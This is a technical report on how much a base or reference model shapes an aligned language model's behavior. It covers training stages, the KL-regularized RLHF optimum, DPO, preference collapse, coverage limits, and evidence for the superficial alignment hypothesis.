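# How much the starting model determines the behavior of an aligned language model

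## The training stages and what a reference model is

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model produces an answer by sampling one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train chat models in stages. Each stage after the first starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) from an earlier stage, and changes those weights further using new data.

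A language model is first trained to predict ordinary text, which takes most of the computation. Later stages turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some of them. Alignment is the part of this later training meant to produce the behavior developers and users intend. OpenAI reported in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the later stages for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of the first. Developers have since put far more into these stages, but alignment "does not begin from a blank slate" (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, 2026), because the model is already largely formed by then.

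Designers of an experiment have to decide which model counts as the starting model and in what sense it can determine behavior. Only then can they measure how much of the finished model's behavior comes from the starting model and how much comes from the data used afterwards.

### From raw text to a chat model

A language model's response to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences" depends on how far its training has progressed.

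In pretraining, the network starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage, and reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports 15.1 trillion for the largest of six open models. After pretraining, a model continues the text it is given. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might well continue a version of the moon prompt with similar requests and never get to an explanation. That continuation is reasonable because a page with one such request, such as a teacher's worksheet, probably has more of them.

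During midtraining, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a different mix of text. Olmo 3 uses 100 billion tokens for this stage and the largest K2-Horizon model uses about 1.9 trillion, with a larger share devoted to mathematics, code and other skills that the finished model needs. Both developers also include text that resembles an assistant's work. Olmo 3's midtraining data include instructions with answers, as well as thinking traces, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before an answer. K2-Horizon's include records of software agents carrying out tasks, already in the format of the finished chat model. Pretraining and midtraining produce the base model, and all later training is called post-training.

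Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts with answers. Someone writes a good reply to the moon prompt (people flew up in a rocket, walked around, picked up some rocks and came home), and training raises the probability of each token in that reply. It does the same for many other examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT and hiring about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. The set for Olmo 3's reasoning model has about 2.3 million examples, and other developers' models generated most of the answers. The model after this stage, called the SFT checkpoint, responds to the moon prompt with an explanation.

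Preference data consist of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. For example, one reply to the moon prompt describes a big rocket, another mentions lunar orbit insertion, and a labeler marks the rocket reply as better for a six-year-old. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, on 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

A reward model estimates how labelers would judge answers that none of them has read. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model. They removed the final layer, which produces the token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number that is higher for the answer labelers preferred.

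Preference optimization then trains the chat model itself to favor preferred answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes a reply to the moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits the change by growing as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed model, called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the actions, and here it is a language model picking tokens. KL divergence measures the distance between the two models, and a setting called beta controls how strong the penalty is. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs and still uses the reference policy in its calculation.

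Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the reward model with a program. In Olmo 3, the program gives 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. For code, it runs tests. A program can also check whether an explanation has at most three sentences, though not whether it suits a six-year-old. Olmo 3 trains on constraints that can be checked this way, with a reward of 1 only when the answer meets all of them. For open-ended chat, another language model scores the answer between 0 and 1.

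Recipes do not always follow this order. For its largest model, the K2 Team goes straight from midtraining to reinforcement learning, trains five specialist models in parallel, merges their weights, and then applies SFT. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT, and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 itself has several starting points. The version that answers without a thinking trace begins its SFT from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version, and a research variant, RL-Zero, begins reinforcement learning from the base model without SFT. "The starting model" can therefore come from different stages of the sequence, and has to be identified separately for each experiment.

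### Which model "base" refers to

In many papers, "base model" means only the starting model, which has often already been instruction-tuned. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, use "base reference policy" for the SFT checkpoint. Sometimes researchers have no choice. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not released a base model for its widely used Qwen 3 32B, so anyone who fine-tunes it starts from a model that Alibaba has already post-trained.

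Similar names make it easy to confuse a base model with its post-trained version. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base and compares its result with GLM-4.5-Air, the vendor's own post-trained release. The two names differ only by the suffix "-Base", so a small mistake in code can load the wrong model.

A true base model can also be the wrong reference if the later checkpoints don't descend from it. *Coopshift* (2026) compares a base, an SFT and an aligned checkpoint from each of seven model lineages. In the InternLM2 lineage, the SFT model descends from InternLM2-Base. The release named InternLM2-7B looks like the obvious base, but it had additional pretraining, so using it would have meant attributing differences that came from pretraining to SFT.

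Midtraining also blurs the line between pretraining and post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses "Base" for the checkpoint that comes after pretraining, midtraining and a further stage that extends the model to longer documents. From here on, this report uses the word in the same sense, which is the usual one. A base model in this sense can have trained on more than raw web text. The Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon base models, for example, both trained on material written to prepare them for post-training.

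### Three roles of a starting model

A starting model can affect preference optimization in three ways, and the phrase "reference model" tends to cover all of them.

The starting model can supply the initialization, the weights before the first update. Whatever training does not change carries over from these weights, including knowledge and habits that no preference pair covers.

A model can serve as the anchor, the reference policy from which the KL penalty measures departures. The anchor affects the whole of training, whereas the initialization only sets where training begins. If the two are different models, the penalty will tend to move the trained model away from its initialization and towards the anchor.

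The starting model can also generate the answers that labelers, reward models or checking programs score. If every reply it generates to a prompt about the moon is a page long, the scoring can't favor a short reply because there are none to compare.

In the standard RLHF pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the SFT checkpoint has all three roles. It generates the pairs of answers that labelers compare, supplies the weights from which training begins, and serves as the reference model from which the penalty measures drift. It often supplies the reward model's initial weights too. Rerunning the pipeline with a different SFT checkpoint therefore changes all of these at once. Any resulting difference in final behavior would be real, but we couldn't tell whether it came through the weights, the penalty or the answers.

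Developers already use different models for these roles sometimes, usually for convenience. In the preference pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Developers who train on a public preference dataset also use answers that another model wrote. For such cases, Rafailov and colleagues first train a stand-in on the preferred answers and use it as the reference policy. The reference policy can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead of an SFT checkpoint, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

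Some training recipes do not anchor the model to a reference. Olmo 3 drops the KL penalty in its reinforcement learning stage. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports the same of GLM-5 and adds that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 through K3 models have no reference policy at all. In such recipes, a claim about "the effect of the reference model" can only be about the initialization and the answers sampled from it.

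To separate these roles, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed. They can change only the reference model, only the initial weights, or only the source of the answers in the preference pairs. Changing only the source of the answers requires a fixed set of pairs, as in DPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own answers, so changing the initial weights also changes the answers from the first step.

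The training prompts can also depend on the starting model. Before reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues had the starting checkpoint try each prompt eight times and discarded those it solved more than 62.5 percent of the time. The same procedure keeps a different set of prompts for another checkpoint, so applying it to a new starting model changes the training data too. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the prompts on both of its starting checkpoints and keeping only those that each one sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

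### What "determine" can mean

People who disagree about how much the base model determines may be measuring different quantities. Three are in common use.

One measure of the starting model's influence is how far the behavior moves when the starting model changes and everything else stays the same. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* uses this design in two reinforcement learning runs that share their prompts, prompt order and random seed, use no KL penalty, and differ only in the starting checkpoint. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) applies the design to a whole pipeline, in which a treated model and a control go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning under identical settings. The opposite design keeps the starting model and changes the training data. For example, Sencar and colleagues compare a baseline with a model that also trained on their SFT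 examples, and with one that trained on those examples and their preference pairs.

Another measure is the share of variance. Researchers train several base models on each of several datasets (later sections call this cross-tuning), measure the behavior of every resulting model, and estimate what fraction of the variance is associated with the base model and what fraction with the data.

The third measure is how much training data it takes to erase a difference. Researchers start with two models that behave differently, train both on growing amounts of the same data, and record how much is needed before the two are indistinguishable on the chosen test. If 500 more preference pairs remove a swap effect of 20 points, the starting model determined little that matters to a developer, even though the effect was large. It determined a great deal if the effect remains after 500,000 pairs.

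### Base effect, data effect and interaction

An invented example illustrates the first two quantities. Two base models, A and B, are each trained on two preference datasets, X and Y. The labelers for X liked short replies, while the labelers for Y did not mind long ones. For prompts like the moon prompt, the score is the percentage of replies that are at most a few sentences long.

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
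|---|---|---|
| Base A | 80 | 50 |
| Base B | 60 | 30 |

Switching from base B to base A adds 20 points with either dataset, which is a base effect. Switching from dataset Y to dataset X adds 30 points with either base, which is a data effect. Scores would be the same across each row if only the base mattered, or down each column if only the data mattered.

The data account for 69 percent of the variance among the four scores, and the base accounts for 31 percent. If the researchers had picked a second dataset closer to X, so that the right-hand column read 70 and 50, the base effect would still be 20 points, but its share of the variance would rise to 80 percent. A share of variance can therefore depend heavily on which bases and datasets the researchers chose to compare.

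The next table has an interaction, meaning that the effect of one ingredient depends on the other.

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 70 | 40 |
| Base B | 40 | 40 |

Dataset X shortens the replies of base A but does not change those of base B. Researchers who used only dataset X would report a 30-point difference between the bases, while those who used only dataset Y would report no difference. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would hold in general, so a study that compares starting models using only one training dataset supports a conclusion about that dataset only. The variance in this example splits equally between base, data and their interaction, so there is no sensible way to say how much of the behavior is due to the base alone.

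The comparisons above ignore noise in the scores. A training run involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model samples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and training the same base on the same data with another seed will give a somewhat different score. If the typical variation (the standard deviation) in a score is 5 points, the difference between two cells varies by about 7 points, and the interaction, which involves all four cells, varies by 10. With one run per cell, an interaction of 10 points could easily be luck. Averaging four runs per cell halves these figures, and only repeated runs can show how large the variation is.

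*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* uses the same seed for different starting models, which gives them the same order of prompts. Chance still affects each training run differently, because different weights produce different answers from the same random draws. Repeating the evaluation does not solve this problem. That study has each model attempt every task five times on one coding benchmark and eight times on another, and Ettinger and colleagues average three evaluation runs for many of their Olmo 3 scores. Such averages give a more precise score for one trained model, but they do not show how a second training run from the same starting model would have turned out.

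## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

With a KL penalty, training balances a high reward against a small departure from the reference policy. This combined objective has an exact optimal solution, in which the reference policy's probabilities are a factor. If training reaches that solution, the theory determines how much changing the reference policy should change the finished model.

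### The objective and its optimum

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference policy, and r(x,y) for the reward. For each prompt, standard RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

average of r(x,y) − β · average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where both averages run over answers sampled from π, and logarithms are natural. The second average is the KL divergence from the reference policy.

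Lambert solves this in a few steps. Dividing by β and merging the two averages turns the problem into minimizing the average of

log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))]

This would be another KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1 over all answers. They don't, so the next step divides them by their sum, Z(x). That sum does not depend on π and has no influence on which π is best. What remains to minimize is the KL divergence between π and the rescaled denominator. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is

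π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer starts with its probability under the reference policy and gains or loses by a factor that depends exponentially on its reward. In a comparison between two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the resulting form:

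log [π_opt(a) / π_opt(b)] = log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

The ratio of two responses' probabilities is the odds between them, so the final log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. The first term comes from the reference policy, and the second depends on the preference data through the reward. A smaller β gives the reward difference more weight relative to the reference log-odds.

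### A worked example

Suppose the moon prompt has only two possible replies, a long one and a short one that labelers want, and the short one earns 1 more unit of reward. One reference policy gives the short reply 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Another gives it 1 percent of the time, odds of 1 to 99. With β at 0.5, the optimum multiplies both odds by exp(2), about 7.4. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by exp(10), about 22,000.

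| Short replies under the reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 2.2% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 20 percent and 1 percent references lead to results 58 percentage points apart when β is 0.5, but less than half a point apart when β is 0.1. The gap in log-odds is 3.2 in every column, because reference and reward add up on the log-odds scale and don't interact there. In percentages, there is a large interaction, so an experiment that reports percentages can find that "the effect of the data depends on the base" even if the formula holds exactly.

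A reply that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability for every value of β, because any factor times zero is zero. An ordinary language model gives every token some probability, however small, so the row for one in a million is more realistic. In that row, the wanted reply reaches only 2 percent even at the strongest setting in the table.

A developer could lower β further, but small differences in reward then dominate. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely under the starting model. An error of the same size in the reward model would shift the odds just as much. The value of β also means little by itself because the formula depends only on r/β, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β.

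The formula also gives the value of β at which a better answer becomes as likely as a more familiar one. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference policy is about 6.7 times as likely to give an answer with a reward of 0.75 as one with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two answers become equally likely at β = 0.132. The trained policy favored the familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10.

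### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. A smaller β means stronger evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's trajectories, which are whole sequences of actions.

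On this reading, preference optimization adjusts the probabilities of answers that the reference policy already gives. Korbak and colleagues note that one can obtain such a posterior without changing any weights, by sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable answers. If a dialogue system must never curse, for example, the target is the original distribution with cursing replies removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion.

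The Bayesian view also explains why training includes the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration, because the average reward doesn't depend on how varied the answers are. They then distinguish between a target distribution that fails to express what people want and a training algorithm that fails to reach the target. A bad reference policy can cause either problem.

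The Bayesian account has acknowledged gaps. It does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and it offers little guidance on choosing β.

### Preference collapse and narrow outputs

Developers usually fit a reward model r using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that labelers prefer answer a to answer b with probability exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]. If 70 percent of labelers prefer a, the reward difference is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The finished model will not necessarily give a in 70 percent of cases.

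*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model generally will not match the labelers' 70-to-30 split. With β at 1, the optimum multiplies the labelers' odds by the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy is evenly divided, the trained model chooses a 70 percent of the time. If the reference favors a by 90 to 10, that rises to 95 percent. If it favors b by 90 to 10, the figure is only 21 percent, so the model still usually gives the answer that most labelers rejected. The calculation assumes a perfect reward model, so better preference data would not help. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family does not help either.

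Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the reference policy is so lopsided that the minority view almost disappears. To see how lopsided real reference policies are, they sampled pairs of answers from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference policy's split was usually close to 0 or 100 percent, while the reward model's preferences covered the whole range. They then trained with a different penalty, under which the optimal policy matches the labelers' split on answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. The average divergence between the trained model's splits and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

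The measurement on pairs probably overstates the problem. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is nearly always far less probable than a short one, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A viewpoint can also be worded in thousands of ways, so the model may express two viewpoints equally often even though particular texts expressing them differ enormously in probability.

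GX-Chen and colleagues argue more generally that the usual objective favors narrow outputs, so a model that loses variety may have solved its training problem correctly. A low β makes the optimum narrow whenever rewards differ, as the factor of 10^43 illustrates. The optimum can also be narrow when rewards are equal. Suppose that several answers to a mathematics problem are correct and all earn a reward of 1. The reward term in the log-odds formula is then zero, so the correct answers keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever β is. If the reference policy gives one method of solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum.

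They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. This collapse is more extreme than the formula predicts, since the two numbers should have kept their starting ratio. The optimum also can't explain the runs that ended on 2, so some of the collapse must come from the training process.

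The proposed remedy follows from the same equation. It sets the reward for every answer above a quality threshold to cancel the reference policy's preference among these good answers. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat with a Qwen3-1.7B model, the better of two variants produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 for both the starting model and a standard algorithm. A developer can thus weaken the reference policy's influence on which good answer the model gives, but only among answers that come up during training.

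Two other papers disagree about how much the KL penalty protects against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10^-43 will never appear. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes the model towards narrow outputs, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. This account fits the formula better. Comparisons of finished models with their base models, discussed later, measure the actual loss of variety.

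### Several reference policies

A developer who is unsure which reference policy to use can penalize departures from several at once, with a weight for each. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. For K references with weights α_1 to α_K that sum to 1, the optimum is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^α_1 · … · π_K(y|x)^α_K · exp(r(x,y)/β)

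where ∝ means "proportional to". The separate references act as one combined reference, their weighted geometric mean. In log-odds, this is an ordinary weighted average of the references, plus the reward term as before.

With equal weights, the 20 percent and 1 percent references from the example combine into one that gives the short reply 4.8 percent of the time, which is closer to 1 percent than to the midpoint of 10.5 percent. With β at 0.5, the optimal model gives the short reply 27 percent of the time. If any reference never gives an answer, the combination never gives it either, so adding references cannot restore a missing answer and may rule out others.

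The result changes if the penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over answers from the reference policy instead of the trained one (the forward KL). The combined reference is then the ordinary average of the references, 10.5 percent in the example, and it includes every answer that any of them gives. The rule that zero stays at zero, which holds for the standard penalty, can also fail. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under the forward KL the optimum can give probability to an answer the reference never produces, if that answer has a higher reward than every answer the reference does produce.

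### Where the reference enters DPO

DPO uses the same optimum in reverse. Instead of starting from a reward and solving for the policy, one can start from a policy and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) drops out again, which is fortunate because computing it would require a sum over all possible answers. Putting the trained model π in place of π_opt gives the probability that a labeler picks the chosen answer, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability. For one pair, the DPO loss is

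−log σ( β · [ (log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)) − (log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

In DPO, the reference policy contributes one fixed number per pair, which is its log-odds for the chosen answer. According to Lambert, developers can compute these numbers in advance and then remove the reference policy from memory. DPO uses each number as a zero point, so it measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference policy's preference, whatever that preference was.

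For example, take a model that currently gives the short reply 20 percent of the time, with β at 0.5. If its reference policy also gives that reply 20 percent of the time, the model has not moved from the reference, and the loss for the pair is log 2, or 0.69. If the reference policy gives it only 1 percent of the time, the same model has already moved far towards the short reply, and the loss is 0.18. The size of the next update also depends on how far the model has moved, so the update pushes towards the short reply about three times as strongly with the 20 percent reference. Two runs with identical weights and data can therefore diverge from the first step if their reference policies differ.

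How far DPO eventually moves the model depends on the labels. If 70 percent of labelers chose the short reply and the data include all their votes, the loss is lowest where the log-odds of that reply over the other have risen by 0.85/β, which matches the RLHF formula. If each pair has only one label, as is common, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so the size of the change depends on the length of training and on the other pairs.

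The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers. Lambert describes how training often lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one more. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair. The preference data do not directly control which answers gain, so the starting weights keep a good deal of influence even where the data seem to cover the prompt.

### Why training stops short of the optimum

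The optimum depends only on the reference policy, the reward and β, not on the initial weights or the source of the sampled answers. It is also unique, so if training always reached it, two runs that differed only in their initial weights would produce the same distribution. Any effect of initialization alone is therefore evidence that training did not reach the optimum. Without a KL penalty, the starting model can affect the result only through the path that training takes, including which of several equally good answers it settles on.

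Real runs take a limited number of steps, and developers often stop early on purpose, which keeps the model near its initial weights even without an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that adding the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its start. At the same distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the quality that the score is meant to measure.

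**Coverage.** In RLHF, the model learns only from answers that it samples. If a model gives the short reply to the moon prompt 20 percent of the time, a set of eight samples includes at least one short reply 83 percent of the time. At 1 percent, a set includes one 8 percent of the time, and at one in a million, almost never. The formula would still give that last model a sizable improvement, but training can't reinforce a reply that the model almost never samples.

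*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) makes this precise with a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of an answer's probability at the optimum to its probability under the reference policy. It is roughly the number of samples needed to get a high-reward answer from the reference policy. For the short reply, with β at 0.1, the ratio is 5 when the reference policy gives that reply a probability of 20 percent, about 100 at 1 percent, and about 21,500 at one in a million.

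Foster and colleagues analyze the need for feedback and computation separately. An algorithm that relies on sampling good answers by chance, such as a version of DPO that samples its own pairs, can need as many reward labels as the coverage coefficient. Algorithms that deliberately seek out informative answers can learn from far fewer labels, however poor the coverage. But poor coverage still increases computation. The paper proves that any algorithm that accesses the model through sampling must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling of about exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. An algorithm can avoid this only by collecting rewards for a sizable share of all possible answers.

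The proof uses a problem in which one good answer is hidden among many. A learner can either search through possible settings of the weights, which takes time exponential in the number of weights, or keep sampling from the reference policy until the answer appears. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few labels and runs in time polynomial in the coverage coefficient. These results apply to a simplified model, comparable to a language model in which only the last layer can change. It is still an open question whether training that changes every layer faces the same limit.

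A base model's pretraining loss is a poor guide to its coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a model's coverage profile as the probability that an answer drawn from the target distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. They prove that a low probability is necessary and sufficient for good results from Best-of-N, a method that samples N answers and keeps the best. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

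Pretraining loss tracks an average over answers, while the coverage profile counts the answers to which the model gives far too little probability. A model can therefore do badly on one measure and well on the other. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is of a rare type, and that the training data contain none. A model that learns to give the rare type zero probability has an infinite KL divergence from the truth, yet it still covers 99.9 percent of answers. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage was the better predictor of success. The last checkpoint, or the one with the lowest loss, may therefore not be the best one to start from.

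**Reward variance.** Training can be slow even when the starting model produces some good answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the reward varies among answers sampled from that model. If nearly all of them score about the same, the gradient is close to zero and training barely changes the model. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times higher, and the actual time may be much longer.

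If the short reply earns a reward of 1 and the long one earns 0, the variance of the reward is 0.16 for the 20 percent model, 0.01 for the 1 percent model and a millionth for the last model. The variance is just as small for a model that nearly always succeeds, which is one reason to discard easy prompts, as the Olmo 3 developers did.

Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can give nearly identical scores to the answers the starting policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one that spreads its scores out. They also prove that a reward model can work well for one starting policy and badly for another, because the two policies produce different answers. Both results assume exact updates and a separate adjustable number for every answer, but experiments with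 models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with them. In some cases, an imperfect reward model gave better results than the true reward. The effect of a preference dataset therefore depends partly on the model it trains.

### What theory leaves to measurement

Predicting a trained model's behavior from the formula requires knowing the reference policy's probability of that behavior. Sampling works well for estimating a probability of 20 percent or 1 percent, but a probability of one in a million takes millions of answers to estimate. The formula predicts the largest differences between starting models for these rare behaviors.

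Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model is the optimum of some reward with any other model as its reference. That reward is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. A single trained model therefore can't contradict the formula, because some reward will always fit. Testing the formula requires separately measured rewards and at least two reference policies or two values of β. The gap in log-odds between models trained from two different references should then stay constant as β changes, and each model's log-odds should rise linearly with 1/β.

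Christian and colleagues also found that reward models trained on the same preference data have different values depending on the language model they start from. The reference policy and the reward are separate terms in the formula, but changing the base model can change both.

The formula is least informative about prompts that are missing from the preference data. It gives a separate optimum for each prompt, so it doesn't predict how training on the moon prompt affects a question about tax law. In a real network, the same weights produce both answers, and what carries over depends on how pretraining has organized those weights. The formula has no term for this effect, and only experiments that change one component at a time can measure it.

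## How little tuning a base model needs, and the superficial alignment hypothesis

A base model can become a passable assistant after training on 1,000 examples, or with no further training if its prompt contains suitable instructions and a few sample answers. One explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and alignment mainly selects a style of answer. Even if this is true, the starting model doesn't necessarily determine most of the finished model's behavior, because a behavior that takes very little tuning to bring out may still depend on which tuning data the developer picks.

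### One thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, alignment teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing it some other way, and to write in an assistant's tone. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a small set of examples should therefore be enough to align a model.

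They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The prompts covered many topics, but the answers kept to a uniform style.

Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 percent. The model also tended to beat a version of LLaMA 65B trained on 52,000 examples. In runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on more varied prompts or better answers raised the scores, but adding more examples alone did not.

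These results date from 2023. The rival systems are long out of date, and the SFT set for Olmo 3's reasoning model is about 2,300 times as large as LIMA's. The careful selection of examples may also have mattered less than it seemed. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. GPT-4 and PaLM-2, used as judges, consistently preferred these models to ones trained on more carefully selected sets. This supports the idea that a small set is enough, but it also suggests that the judges may partly favor longer answers.

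### Few changed weights, or none

Developers can also tune a model while leaving nearly all of its weights alone. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collects several such results. A common method called LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices, which contain less than 1 percent as many numbers as the model. Another method, BitDelta, compresses the difference between a fully tuned model and its base model to about 1 bit per weight. The compressed version performs almost as well as the fully tuned model on the tasks that BitDelta's developers tested.

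Alignment can also work without changing any weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much aligned models differ from their base models, token by token. They had the aligned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token.

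When Llama-2-7B's chat version answered 1,000 prompts, the token it chose was also the base model's top choice at an average of 77.7 percent of positions, and was among the base model's top three at 92.2 percent. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals, such as "cannot". Words that carried facts usually ranked first in both models, and the two models agreed more closely as the answer went on.

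This method favors the base model, because it always continues text that the aligned model has written and never has to start an answer itself. A few tokens can also matter a great deal. In a 250-token answer, 8 percent is 20 tokens, and writing "cannot" instead of "Here" at one of them can turn help into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get base models to answer like an assistant by prompting alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question. The prompt describes a helpful and responsible assistant in general terms, then gives three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored most answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful requests.

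| Llama-2-7B with | Average score | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Plainly written sample answers | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| URIAL, three samples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| URIAL, eight samples | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| SFT and RLHF (the chat version) | 4.47 | 5.00 |

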